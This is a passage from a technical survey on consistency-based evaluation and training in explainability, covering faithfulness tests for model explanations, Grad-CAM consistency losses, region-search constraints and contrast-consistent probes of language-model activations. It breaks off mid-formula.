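The unlearning test is also fairly easy to pass, because a text passes if unlearning any one step changes the answer. The tuning for Gemma required unlearning to leave at least 95% of unrelated answers unchanged. If each step had a 5% chance of changing the answer by accident, a text with eight steps would pass about a third of the time. Gemma's 27% pass rate could therefore be mostly accidental, but the Llama models' rates are too high for that.

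### Testing the tests

It would help to try the tests on explanations already known to be true or false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, did this by changing what a model believes. They gave one copy of a model the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and another the false fact that Rihanna is a lawyer. Both should deny that Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons, so the explanation that fits one copy is false for the other. A test's "diagnosticity" is the share of such pairs in which it scores the true explanation higher:

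$$D=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z}\mathbf{1}\big[F(u)>F(v)\big]$$

Z is the set of pairs, u the faithful explanation, v the unfaithful one and F the test's score. Guessing would give 0.5.

No test beat guessing on all four tasks with both models. The filler test scored 0.82 on simple facts with a Qwen model and 0.28 with a Gemma model. CC-SHAP, applied to chains of thought, scored 0.94 on analogies with Gemma and 0.32 with Qwen. The paraphrase test was the most reliable, scoring significantly above 0.5 in five of eight cases, but its best score was 0.61. No test was significantly better than guessing on questions that needed several steps of reasoning.

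Some of these failures may not be due to flaws in the tests. The method for changing beliefs worked poorly on the analogy task, so the supposedly true explanations may have been false. The formula also counts a tie as a failure, which penalizes tests that only pass or fail an explanation. The pass-or-fail version of the filler test scored 0.008 on simple facts, while the version that measures the change in probability scored 0.82. Even so, the large differences between models suggest that we can't assume these tests' scores are reliable for a new model.

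### What follows from the disagreement

Some disagreement is harmless because the tests address different questions. *Navigating Disagreement* argues that faithfulness is a shared requirement with some details left open. Tests differ in what they take an explanation to claim, which changed inputs they compare and how they combine the results. These choices have to be based on the explanation's purpose. For instance, US lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, which justifies some ways of testing an explanation and leaves others open. Someone monitoring a language model for hidden influences needs the cue-mention test, even if the filler test shows that the text helps the model reach its answer.

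Sun and colleagues examined how much the tests have in common by training models to do better on one test and measuring their results on the others. They used three models and two sets of questions. Training on one of the four text-altering tests improved results on another of them in 96 of 144 comparisons. Training on the unlearning test improved results on the text-based measures, including CC-SHAP, in 47 of 55 comparisons. The gains were small, but such results would be unlikely if the tests had nothing in common.

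The exception was the paraphrase score, which bears directly on consistency. Training on added mistakes made it worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that the paraphrase test rewards a model for keeping its answer the same, while the other text-altering tests reward it for changing its answer. When they merged two Llama models, one trained on truncation and one on filler, the truncation score rose from 0.12 to 0.38, but the paraphrase score moved from −0.02 to −0.04, further from its ideal of zero.

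Training a model to give the same answer when a text is reworded also trains it for the paraphrase test, so a better score on that test shows little more than that the training worked. The cue-mention rate can have the opposite problem and make a model look worse even when fewer influences are hidden. Suppose a model switches to the answer suggested by a cue 100 times and mentions the cue in 20 of those cases. After consistency training, it switches only 10 times and mentions the cue once. The cue-mention rate has halved from 20% to 10%, although the number of unmentioned influences has fallen from 80 to 9. To interpret the rate, a reader also needs to know how often the cue still changes the answer.

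## Saliency maps trained to move with the image

Flipping a photograph of a dog should also flip the saliency map for "dog". Researchers have built several training losses on this requirement, mostly using Grad-CAM or its predecessor, class activation mapping (CAM). What such a loss can achieve depends on what the map computes.

### How Grad-CAM makes a map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from a late layer of a convolutional network. The layer holds a stack of feature maps, each a coarse grid of numbers showing where the network found some pattern. The first step gives each feature map a weight. For feature map Aᵏ and the raw score y of a class, the weight is the average gradient of the score over the grid's Z positions:

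$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The second step adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

$$M_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Suppose a fur pattern has a weight of 0.5 for "dog" and a wheel pattern has a weight of −0.2. A position with a fur value of 4 and a wheel value of 1 gets 1.8. A position with no fur and a wheel value of 3 gets −0.6, which is set to 0. The grid is only 14 by 14 in two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, so the program enlarges it to cover the image.

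Some networks, including the widely used ResNet-50, end by averaging each feature map and passing the averages through a single linear layer. Grad-CAM applied to these feature maps gives the same result as CAM, apart from a constant factor and the removal of negative values. Before the negative values are removed, the map divides the class score exactly among the grid positions, except for a fixed offset.

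In other networks the weights are an approximation. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, point out that Grad-CAM combines the feature maps differently from the network, so the saliency map may not show what contributed to the output. For example, if a feature map has two positions and the network's score is the first value minus the second, the gradients are 1 and −1. The weight is their average, zero, so the saliency map is blank even though the score depends on both positions.

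Even when a map divides the score exactly, it divides it among positions in a late layer, each of which depends on a wide area of the image. A hospital token in the corner of an X-ray could therefore affect a value that the map displays over the lungs. Making the map move with the image would not correct this.

### Earlier constraints and their aims

Early versions of the constraint were meant to improve classifiers or object outlines. In *Visual Attention Consistency under Image Transforms for Multi-Label Image Classification*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2019) used it to label photographs of people more accurately with terms such as "sunglasses" and "jeans". They ran each image and a transformed copy through the same network, lined up the two CAM maps and added their mean squared difference to the classification loss. With flips and scaling, mean average precision (a standard accuracy score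 for this task) rose from 83.4% to 86.8%. With flips alone, it reached 86.3% with the constraint and 84.2% with ordinary training on flipped copies, so the gain did not come only from the extra images.

Guo and colleagues also measured inconsistency directly on test images, where it fell from 93.23 to 2.85 for flips and from 64.34 to 0.74 for scaling. Smaller map values would also lower this measure, but the classification loss limits how far they can shrink because their averages determine the classification scores. These results are good evidence that a training constraint can make maps steadier, but Guo and colleagues did not test whether the maps were faithful.

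Other researchers used the constraint for segmentation, or outlining objects pixel by pixel. Because outlines are expensive to draw by hand, weakly supervised segmentation trains the network only on labels for whole images and uses its CAM map as a rough outline. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Self-supervised Scale Equivariant Network for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, noticed that these maps spill into the background around small objects and shrink to the most distinctive part of large ones, such as a dog's head. Penalizing the difference between the maps for an image at two sizes raised the maps' overlap with the true outlines from 47.3% to 49.8%.

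A year later, the same group explained the problem more generally. When an image moves, a correct outline moves with it, but the label "dog" stays the same, so training on labels alone does nothing to make the map move. In *Self-supervised Equivariant Attention Mechanism for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) raised the overlap from 47.4% to 49.9% with the consistency penalty alone, and to 55.1% after adding a module that refines the map using similar pixels. Their first attempt to make the refined maps agree failed because the module soon assigned every pixel in an image to the same class. They prevented this by comparing each refined map with the unrefined map of the other copy.

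*All-pairs Consistency Learning for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) extends the idea to transformers, which divide an image into patches. It compares attention matrices, which record how strongly each patch draws on every other patch. Flipping the image reorders the patches, so the method restores the matrix's original order before comparing.

A saliency map that outlines an object more accurately can be a less faithful explanation. If a classifier recognizes dogs by their heads, a faithful map marks only the head, and a segmentation researcher would count the missing body as an error.

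### The contrastive loss

Pillai, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, had explanations in mind from the start. Their method, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), requires an image's map to move with the image and also to differ from the maps of other images. Let M(x) be the Grad-CAM map of image x, and let Tᵢ be a random crop, rescaling or flip applied to image i. For a batch of n images, the loss for image i is

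$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)},\qquad s_{ij}=\cos\big(T_i(M(x_i)),\,M(T_j(x_j))\big)$$

and the full training loss is the classification loss plus λ times the sum of the Lᵢ.

The similarity between the transformed map of the original image and the map of the transformed image, which form the positive pair, is sᵢᵢ. If the map moves perfectly with the image, sᵢᵢ is 1. Both maps explain the class that the network predicted for the original image, so the loss can use unlabelled images.

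The other similarities compare the image's map with the maps of the other images in the batch. These negative pairs are meant to stop the network from producing the same blob, or a uniform haze, for every image. Pillai and colleagues tested this by replacing the loss with a plain penalty on the positive pair. On ImageNet, the share of the map's total value that fell inside the box around the object was 54.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50, 71.8% with CGC and only 39.8% without the negative pairs, because the maps had spread across the whole image. The network without negative pairs still classified 74.8% of images correctly, slightly more than with CGC. The task loss had kept the classifier accurate without keeping its maps informative, which weakens the argument that the task loss rules out trivial explanations. That argument looked sounder for Schwarzschild and colleagues' small tabular networks.

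However, the negative pairs can also penalize faithful maps. Two photographs with a dog in the same place should have similar maps, but the loss pushes those maps apart. If a classifier relied on a token in the corner of every X-ray, faithful maps would tend to mark similar places, and the loss would penalize that similarity.

The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss separates high similarities from low ones. Pillai and colleagues set it to 0.5, so a pair whose similarity is 0.5 higher than another's counts about 2.7 times as much in the sum. The weight λ controls how much the maps count relative to classification. For a smaller network, ResNet-18, the share of the map inside the box rose from 54.5% with no constraint to 66.2% with λ at 0.5, then fell to 52.6% with λ at 2. Pillai and colleagues expected too high a weight to do harm, because the loss would then act on noisy maps.

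This loss is a poor measure of consistency because it depends only on the differences between similarities. In a batch of 32, if the positive similarity is 0.8 and every negative similarity is 0.6, the loss is 3.08. If the positive similarity falls to 0.7 and the negative ones fall to 0.2, the maps are less consistent, but the loss improves to 2.52. Pillai and colleagues' main numerical evidence of greater consistency on new images is a fall in this loss from 3.15 to 2.64, also in batches of 32. Some or all of that fall could be due to maps differing more between images.

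Pillai and colleagues also report that the insertion score rose from 0.486 to 0.522, but they give no deletion score. Their check with a second explanation method, contrastive top-down attention, is more revealing. It placed 74.8% of its map inside the box for the ordinary network and 75.5% for the CGC network, a gain of 0.7 points compared with 17 for Grad-CAM. This may mean that the ordinary network already relied mostly on the object, and that training mainly changed how Grad-CAM displayed that reliance. This reading is compatible with their own description, in which they assume that Grad-CAM is truthful and train a model "tuned to be explainable for a given explanation method".

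### Testing the contrastive loss on brain scans

In October 2026, Akter and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained with CGC. They used 3,064 magnetic resonance images from 233 patients, and each image showed one of three types of brain tumour. Radiologists had outlined every tumour, but the training did not use the outlines. The researchers divided the patients into five groups, or folds, and tested each network on a fold left out of its training. The table gives averages and standard deviations across the folds.

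| Measure | Ordinary training | CGC | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% ± 1.91 | 94.87% ± 1.56 | Higher |
| Map's peak falls inside the tumour (pointing game) | 27.24% ± 3.76 | 36.02% ± 4.00 | Higher |
| Share of the map inside the tumour | 11.17% ± 1.60 | 18.01% ± 2.70 | Higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 | Higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 | Lower |
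| Region removal | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 | Higher |

Both measures of localization improved by about two standard deviations or more. In the removal tests, insertion improved and deletion got worse, but both changes were smaller than the variation between folds. Region removal stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that a gain in localization is not evidence of a gain in faithfulness, and their results support that.

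The results for individual tumour types suggest that the overall removal scores are not very informative. For meningioma, CGC improved deletion from 0.69 to 0.41 and worsened insertion from 0.96 to 0.90, the reverse of the overall pattern. With ordinary training, the meningioma probability stayed high whether parts of the scan were added or removed. The probability for pituitary tumours was low in both tests, at 0.43 on insertion and 0.07 on deletion. If the network tends to classify any damaged scan as a meningioma, whichever part is missing, as seems likely, the scores partly measure that tendency.

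The ordinary network identified 94.9% of pituitary tumours correctly, but the map's peak fell inside the tumour in only 7.1% of cases. Akter and colleagues cite earlier research showing that information outside the tumour, such as the anatomy visible in the chosen slice, is enough to predict the tumour type in this dataset. A network could therefore do well without using the tumour, and a map that moved onto the tumour might be moving away from the evidence the network uses. Painting out the tumours and checking whether the network's answer changed would have tested this more directly, but the study reports no such test.

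The study has two further limitations. Every run used the same random seed, so the folds show how results vary between patients but not between training runs. The researchers also did not measure consistency, meaning how well the maps moved with the image. They only show a few flipped scans on which the CGC maps look more alike. The study separates localization from faithfulness, but it does not establish how much stability the constraint added.

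### Constraining a search over regions

In July 2026, Jiao and colleagues rejected gradient maps as a training target because such maps can agree while the evidence behind them differs. Their alternative, the search over 16 image regions, uses a method called LIMA. It starts from a black image and at each step adds the region that gives the highest score

$$\Psi(S)=p(S)+\big[1-p(X\setminus S)\big]+c(S)$$

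where S is the set of regions chosen so far, p(S) is the probability of the predicted class when the network sees only those regions, and p(X∖S) is its probability when they are missing from the image X. The last term, c(S), measures the network's overall confidence when it sees only S. The search stops when p(S) reaches 0.7.

A search made of yes-or-no choices has no gradient to train on, so Jiao and colleagues constrain the scores behind the choices. They take the ordered list of regions from the original image and find the matching regions in the transformed copy. Let qᵢ(r) be the score after adding region r at step i, and rᵢ* the region that should win. The training loss adds a ranking term and a stopping term:

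$$L_{\text{rank}}=\underset{i,\,r}{\text{average}}\;\max\big(0,\;q_i(r)-q_i(r_i^*)+\delta\big)$$

$$L_{\text{stop}}=\max\big(0,\;0.7-p(\tilde S)+\delta\big)$$

Here S̃ is the full set of matching regions in the transformed copy, and δ is a margin. Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the region that should score highest scores 1.8. Another region that scores 1.9 adds a penalty of 0.2, while one that scores 1.6 adds none. The ranking term makes the search follow the same path on both images, and the stopping term requires the chosen regions to be enough for the network to recognize the copy.

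The method applies this loss only when the network classifies the original image correctly and confidently and the search needs only a small area. These conditions reduce the risk of reinforcing a bad explanation, but a hospital token could still meet all of them, because it is small and can lead the network to a confident, correct answer.

The table shows results for two sizes of vision transformer, ViT-B and ViT-L, on a 100-class version of ImageNet. GC is an earlier gradient-based method that trains on synthetic composite images.

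| Network | Training | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| ViT-B | GC | 91.9% | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| ViT-B | CGC | 92.6% | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| ViT-B | Region search | 93.3% | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| ViT-L | Ordinary | 92.2% | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| ViT-L | GC | 89.8% | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| ViT-L | CGC | 90.1% | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
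| ViT-L | Region search | 91.9% | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.02 |

CGC more than doubled the deletion score on ViT-B, a marked worsening. On ViT-L, CGC's deletion score was slightly better than with ordinary training, and GC's was slightly better on both networks.

### Who scored the explanations

The comparison is uneven because the new method was tested on the explanations it had been trained on. According to an appendix, LIMA produced all the stability, insertion and deletion scores. The insertion score is the area under p(S) as the search adds regions, and the deletion score is the area under p(X∖S). The search chooses regions to raise p(S) and lower p(X∖S), and the training loss uses the same quantities.

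Because these networks are transformers, Jiao and colleagues trained GC and CGC on maps from Grad-ECLIP, another gradient-based method, and then scored them with LIMA. CGC's stability of 0.13 shows that its training did not make LIMA's region search more consistent, but the Grad-ECLIP maps it constrained could still have become steadier.

The stability score also favours small explanations. It measures the overlap between the regions chosen for an image and for its flipped copy, as a share of all the regions chosen for either, with a further penalty if those regions together cover more than two-thirds of the image. For ViT-B, the chosen regions covered 55% of the image on average with ordinary training and 31% with the new method. Picking regions at random at about those sizes would give average scores of 0.09 (9 of 16 regions) and 0.20 (5 of 16). The reported scores are 0.05 higher than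 this for ordinary training, at 0.14, and 0.07 higher for the new method, at 0.27.

Much of the improvement in stability could therefore come from smaller explanations. The calculation is rough because areas vary between images. Other tables in the paper also give areas of 24% and 37% for what appears to be the same trained network. With those areas, random picking would score between 0.16 and 0.23, still well above 0.09.

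Jiao and colleagues checked how well the benefits carried over to Grad-ECLIP, but only for localization, and they accept that the transfer is partial. On ViT-B, the share of the explanation inside the object's box rose from 55% to 68% with LIMA, but only from 74.0% to 75.0% with Grad-ECLIP. The Grad-ECLIP pointing-game score fell from 86.6% to 86.4%. On ViT-L, the Grad-ECLIP scores improved more, from 49.1% to 55.9% for the pointing game and from 44.8% to 50.5% for the share inside the box, but CGC did slightly better on both.

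CGC's results with Grad-ECLIP were also mixed. On ViT-B, CGC lowered the share inside the box from 74.0% to 64.0%, even though its training used Grad-ECLIP maps. Pillai and colleagues found large localization gains with Grad-CAM on ResNets, but these gains do not seem to extend to every network.

Accuracy on altered images is more independent evidence because measuring it involves no explanations. Training with the region search raised average accuracy on cropped, rotated, warped and rescaled images by 0.55 percentage points for a ResNet-50 and 0.33 for another convolutional network, but lowered their accuracy on ordinary images by 0.12 and 0.30 points. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual poses and settings, a ViT-B network improved from 36.1% to 40.9%. These gains suggest that the training changed the networks and made them somewhat more robust. But CGC also raised ObjectNet accuracy,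 to 39.1%, so a more consistent search isn't needed for much of that gain.

### Choosing which explanation to constrain

Jiao and colleagues have the better argument about what to constrain. To satisfy a constraint on a region search, a network has to change its outputs when someone shows or removes parts of the image. A constraint on Grad-CAM is easier to satisfy, because Grad-CAM maps can change radically without any change in the network's probabilities. The brain-scan study fits this argument, because the constraint moved the maps towards the tumours but didn't consistently improve results in the removal tests. The very small gain that Pillai and colleagues found with a second explanation method fits it too.

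The evidence that the region search produces more faithful explanations is weaker than the argument for it. The studies used different networks, images and explanation methods, but in each one the constraint brought its clearest gains on the explanation used in training, and little or uneven gains elsewhere. Constraining Grad-CAM should therefore produce better-looking Grad-CAM maps, and constraining a region search should improve region-search scores, but neither result shows that explanations of the network have become more faithful in general.

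Basing the constraint on the network's outputs isn't enough either, because the results also depend on how the search scores regions. When Jiao and colleagues dropped the removal term from the score and kept the two terms that measure regions shown alone, stability was 0.05 and insertion 0.21, both worse than with ordinary training, and the chosen regions grew to cover 81% of the image. With the removal term and the confidence term, stability was 0.26 and insertion 0.67. A useful target seems to need a test of what happens when the evidence is removed.

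The stopping term comes close to training on the insertion test. Yoshikawa and Iwata train on insertion and deletion directly, without any consistency constraint. Both tests normally switch pixels on or off by rank, which gives no usable gradient for training, so Yoshikawa and Iwata fade pixels in and out smoothly instead. Their networks scored better on both tests on every dataset and remained accurate. But as with training for the paraphrase test, the higher scores are evidence of little more than successful training.

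A stronger comparison would apply both kinds of constraint to networks with a known shortcut, such as Adebayo and colleagues' X-ray models that depend on a hospital tag. Adding and removing the tag would show how much each network still relied on it after training. A third explanation method, used in neither constraint, could then show whether the maps changed with that reliance.

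## Probes trained to give a statement and its negation opposite answers

Consistency training on saliency maps changes the classifier as well as its maps, so it is hard to tell which improved. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids this problem by training only a small probe on the language model's activations, without changing the model's weights.

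It is unclear whether such a probe tracks what is true, what the model represents as true, or what drives the model's output. Suppose a model is prompted to play a superstitious character and writes that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. The statement is false, and the model may represent it as false, but the character's beliefs determined the output. A probe that answers "false" is correct and may match what the model represents, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote the statement.

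### How CCS works

CCS needs a set of yes-or-no questions, but not their correct answers. It completes each question with both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts form a contrast pair, and exactly one of them is true. The language model processes both, and CCS takes the activations at the last token of each, φ(x⁺) for "yes" and φ(x⁻) for "no".

The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is the final word. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "yes" activation from every "yes" activation, and do the same for "no":

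$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+)=\phi(x_i^+)-\mu^+,\qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-)=\phi(x_i^-)-\mu^-$$

The probe then turns each normalized activation into a number between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the text is true:

$$p(x)=\sigma\big(\theta^{\top}\tilde\phi(x)+b\big)$$

Here θ is a direction in activation space, b is an offset, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses θ and b to minimize the average of this loss over all the pairs, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the outputs for "yes" and "no":

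$$L=\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min\{p^+,p^-\}^2$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second, the confidence loss, is zero when at least one of the two probabilities is zero.

| Output for "yes" | Output for "no" | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
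| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe trained with only the consistency loss could reach zero loss by answering 0.5 to everything, and one trained with only the confidence loss could do so by answering 0 to everything.

To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checks whether the result is above 0.5. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give an average of 0.9. Outputs of 0.1 and 0.9 give an average of 0.1 but have the same loss, so training can't determine whether a high average means "yes" or "no". Burns and colleagues describe a way to settle this without labels, but in their evaluations they used whichever reading was more accurate on the test set, so even a useless probe scores at least 50%.

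### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, on subjects including film reviews, news topics and common sense. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the datasets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that half were "yes", and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the models' own answers.

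They then tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with questions that had wrong answers. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is the best evidence in the original work that a probe can find information that the output doesn't reflect, although it comes from a single model.

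### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can perfectly satisfy the loss that Burns and colleagues used. Burns and colleagues had expected few features other than truth to satisfy it.

Take any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe output h for the "yes" text and 1 − h for the "no" text. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so the outputs are 1 and 0. The two parts of the loss are then

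$$\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2=0,\qquad \min\{h,\,1-h\}^2=0$$

The confidence loss is zero because the smaller of h and 1 − h is always 0 when h is either 0 or 1. The probe's average answer is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though it answers every question according to its number of letters. A real probe can only approach this loss, because a sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1.

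Their second theorem covers probes with imperfect losses. It uses a corrected confidence loss, because the original favours low outputs for no good reason:

$$L_{\text{conf}}=\min\{p^+,\;p^-,\;1-p^+,\;1-p^-\}^2$$

For any probe and any rule g, there is another probe that follows g on every question and has exactly the same loss (ignoring exact ties at 0.5). The new probe keeps the old outputs wherever the old answer matches g. Everywhere else, it replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. This changes the sign of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1, so its square, the consistency loss, stays the same. The four numbers in the confidence loss only swap places. The average answer changes from a to 1 − a, so the new probe gives the opposite answer. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.1 and 0.7. The loss is 0.05 both times, but the average answer moves from 0.8 to 0.2.

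Farquhar and colleagues stress that the theorems prove only that these probes exist. Training may not find them, and a linear probe may not be able to represent them. The second limit matters little when the training set is small, because a linear probe can usually fit almost any division of the training questions if the activations have more dimensions than there are texts. But a probe that fitted the number of letters this way would probably fail on new questions, unless the model represented that number. The theorems therefore establish that a low loss is not enough to show that a probe has found truth, but not how often trained probes find something else.

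### Probes that learned a distraction

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS training produces, using film reviews and the activations of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The task was to say whether each review was positive or negative. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. They trained CCS from 50 random starting points and compared it with two standard methods that also use contrast pairs. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the difference between the "yes" and "no" activations varies most, and k-means sorts these differences into two clusters.

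All three methods did well on the ordinary prompts. With the extra words, their accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by "Banana" and "Shed" instead. The CCS results depended on the starting point, and many probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy. A probe trained on the correct answers still worked well, so the information about the reviews was still in the activations.

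Real datasets are unlikely to contain such a strange feature, so the next experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and said that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The unsupervised methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A T5 model fine-tuned to follow instructions was more resistant, and the effect was clear only when Alice repeated the opinion several times.

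Farquhar and colleagues note that these probes may not have learned an opinion. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" twice, first as Alice's view and then as the proposed answer, so a probe could reproduce the result by detecting whether the two words match.

A third experiment avoided this by never giving Alice's opinion of the text being classified. The task was to choose the topic of a short text, and half of the texts were about companies. The prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "company", and it included worked examples in which she answered correctly except when the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would give for companies, while remaining accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means stayed accurate on both companies and other topics.

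### Normalizing within clusters

It may seem strange that "Banana" can mislead a CCS probe. The word appears in both texts of a pair, so it should cancel out when the probe compares them. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how it could survive. Language models sometimes represent a combination of two features along a direction of its own. Suppose that one direction has these values:

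| | Text ends "positive" | Text ends "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| With "Banana" | +1 | −1 |
| With "Shed" | −1 | +1 |

A probe that reads this direction gives opposite answers to the two texts in every pair, so it satisfies the consistency loss. The usual normalization doesn't remove the pattern, because each column already has a mean of zero.

Laurito and colleagues address this by normalizing similar prompts together. They average the two activations in each pair, which cancels whatever differs between the texts, including their truth. They then cluster these averages, which ideally puts the "Banana" prompts in one cluster and the "Shed" prompts in another. Finally, they normalize the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster. In the "Banana" cluster, every "positive" text has the value +1, so subtracting the average leaves 0 and the pattern disappears. The difference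 between true and false texts remains, because the "positive" text is true for some reviews in the cluster and false for others.

In a test on Mistral-7B with random words added to the prompts, cluster normalization raised the average accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% and that of PCA from 51% to 81%. A probe trained with labels reached 94%. When the prompts contained Alice's opinion, CCS improved from 56% to 77%, but PCA only from 68% to 69%.

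The baseline results were also less alarming than those of Farquhar and colleagues. Ordinary CCS probes on Mistral-7B did badly when Alice gave an opinion, but only a few had learned to predict her opinion. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the anti-capitalist result on any of three models, and CCS remained accurate on all three with or without their method.

Cluster normalization assumes that each cluster contains both true and false texts. If the "positive" text were true for every review in a cluster, normalization would remove information about truth along with the distraction. Ordinary CCS has the same weakness across a whole dataset, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* warns that an uneven mix of correct answers in training data can make the method fail. Balancing the classes therefore uses some information about the answers.

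### Whether the loss or the contrast pairs do the work

PCA performs much like CCS despite having no consistency loss. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation, based on the original results, that PCA is roughly 97–98% as effective. In their own experiments, CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. They conclude that the consistency loss probably contributes little.

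But PCA on contrast pairs is not free of consistency either. Let a and b be the positions of the "yes" and "no" activations along some direction. After normalization both have an average of zero, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(a-b)=\mathbb{E}[a^2]+\mathbb{E}[b^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[ab]$$

PCA looks for the direction that makes this variance largest. The first two terms grow when the activations lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term increases the total when a and b have opposite signs, which is consistency. If b always equals −a, the variance is 4E[a²], and if b always equals a, it is zero. Comparing a statement with its negation therefore makes PCA favor consistency without any special loss.

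Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, replaced the CCS loss with a simpler one. For a direction of fixed length, let σ_d² be the mean squared distance between the two activations in a pair, measured along that direction, and let σ_m² be the mean square of their sum. The new loss is

$$L_{\text{MD}}=(\lambda-1)\,\sigma_d^2+\lambda\,\sigma_m^2$$

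Minimizing the loss moves the activations for a statement and its negation apart while keeping their midpoint near zero, and λ sets the balance between these aims. The best version averaged 75.6% over five datasets and four sets of activations, compared with 73.1% for PCA and 71.1% for CCS. However, Fry and colleagues used labels to choose λ, which gave their method an advantage.

Probes with random directions averaged 63.9% in the same tests, and probes trained on the correct answers averaged 86.7%. CCS training added only about seven points over a random direction on normalized contrast pairs. Fry and colleagues attribute most of the method's success to the data.

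They also advise against treating a CCS probe's outputs as probabilities. On one set of reading questions, the probe for UnifiedQA's encoder gave confident answers and was right 52.3% of the time. The probe for its decoder gave answers close to 0.5 and was right 97.8% of the time. This is possible because only the order of the two outputs matters:

$$p^+>p^-\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \theta^{\top}\big(\tilde\phi(x^+)-\tilde\phi(x^-)\big)>0$$

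Outputs of 0.51 and 0.49 lead to the same answer as outputs of 0.99 and 0.01.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, ran the most direct test of the CCS loss. On five datasets where CCS worked well with Llama-2-7B, they removed one half of the loss at a time. Average accuracy on each dataset was between 87% and 100% with the full loss, 81% and 100% with only the confidence loss, and 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss. Adding the consistency loss to the confidence loss raised accuracy by six points on one dataset and by three or fewer on the others.

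The consistency loss does badly alone because a probe can satisfy it trivially by picking a direction along which the activations hardly vary. Every output is then close to 0.5, so the two outputs in each pair add up to about one. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions with a lot of variation, which in these datasets often include truth. Schouten and Bloem argue that what matters is relative consistency, meaning that the sum of the two activations should vary little along a direction compared with the activations themselves.

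Schouten and Bloem turned this idea into an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution and avoids CCS's dependence on random starting points. It also ranks all the directions by how well they separate the pairs, so a researcher can see whether a dataset isolates one feature. COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, did not. For example, after "A man cut in front of me in the long line", the options are "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him". The top direction tracked whether an answer was pleasant or unpleasant. The second predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS probe. A dataset's most consistent direction can therefore track something other than truth, even when nobody has added a distracting feature. But Schouten and Bloem had to inspect examples to recognize this, and they needed the correct answers to measure the second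 direction's accuracy.

### Labels that predict one another

Newer work looks for stronger forms of consistency than negation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a whole set of labels that fit together. For a dataset D of examples xᵢ with proposed labels yᵢ, it tries to maximize

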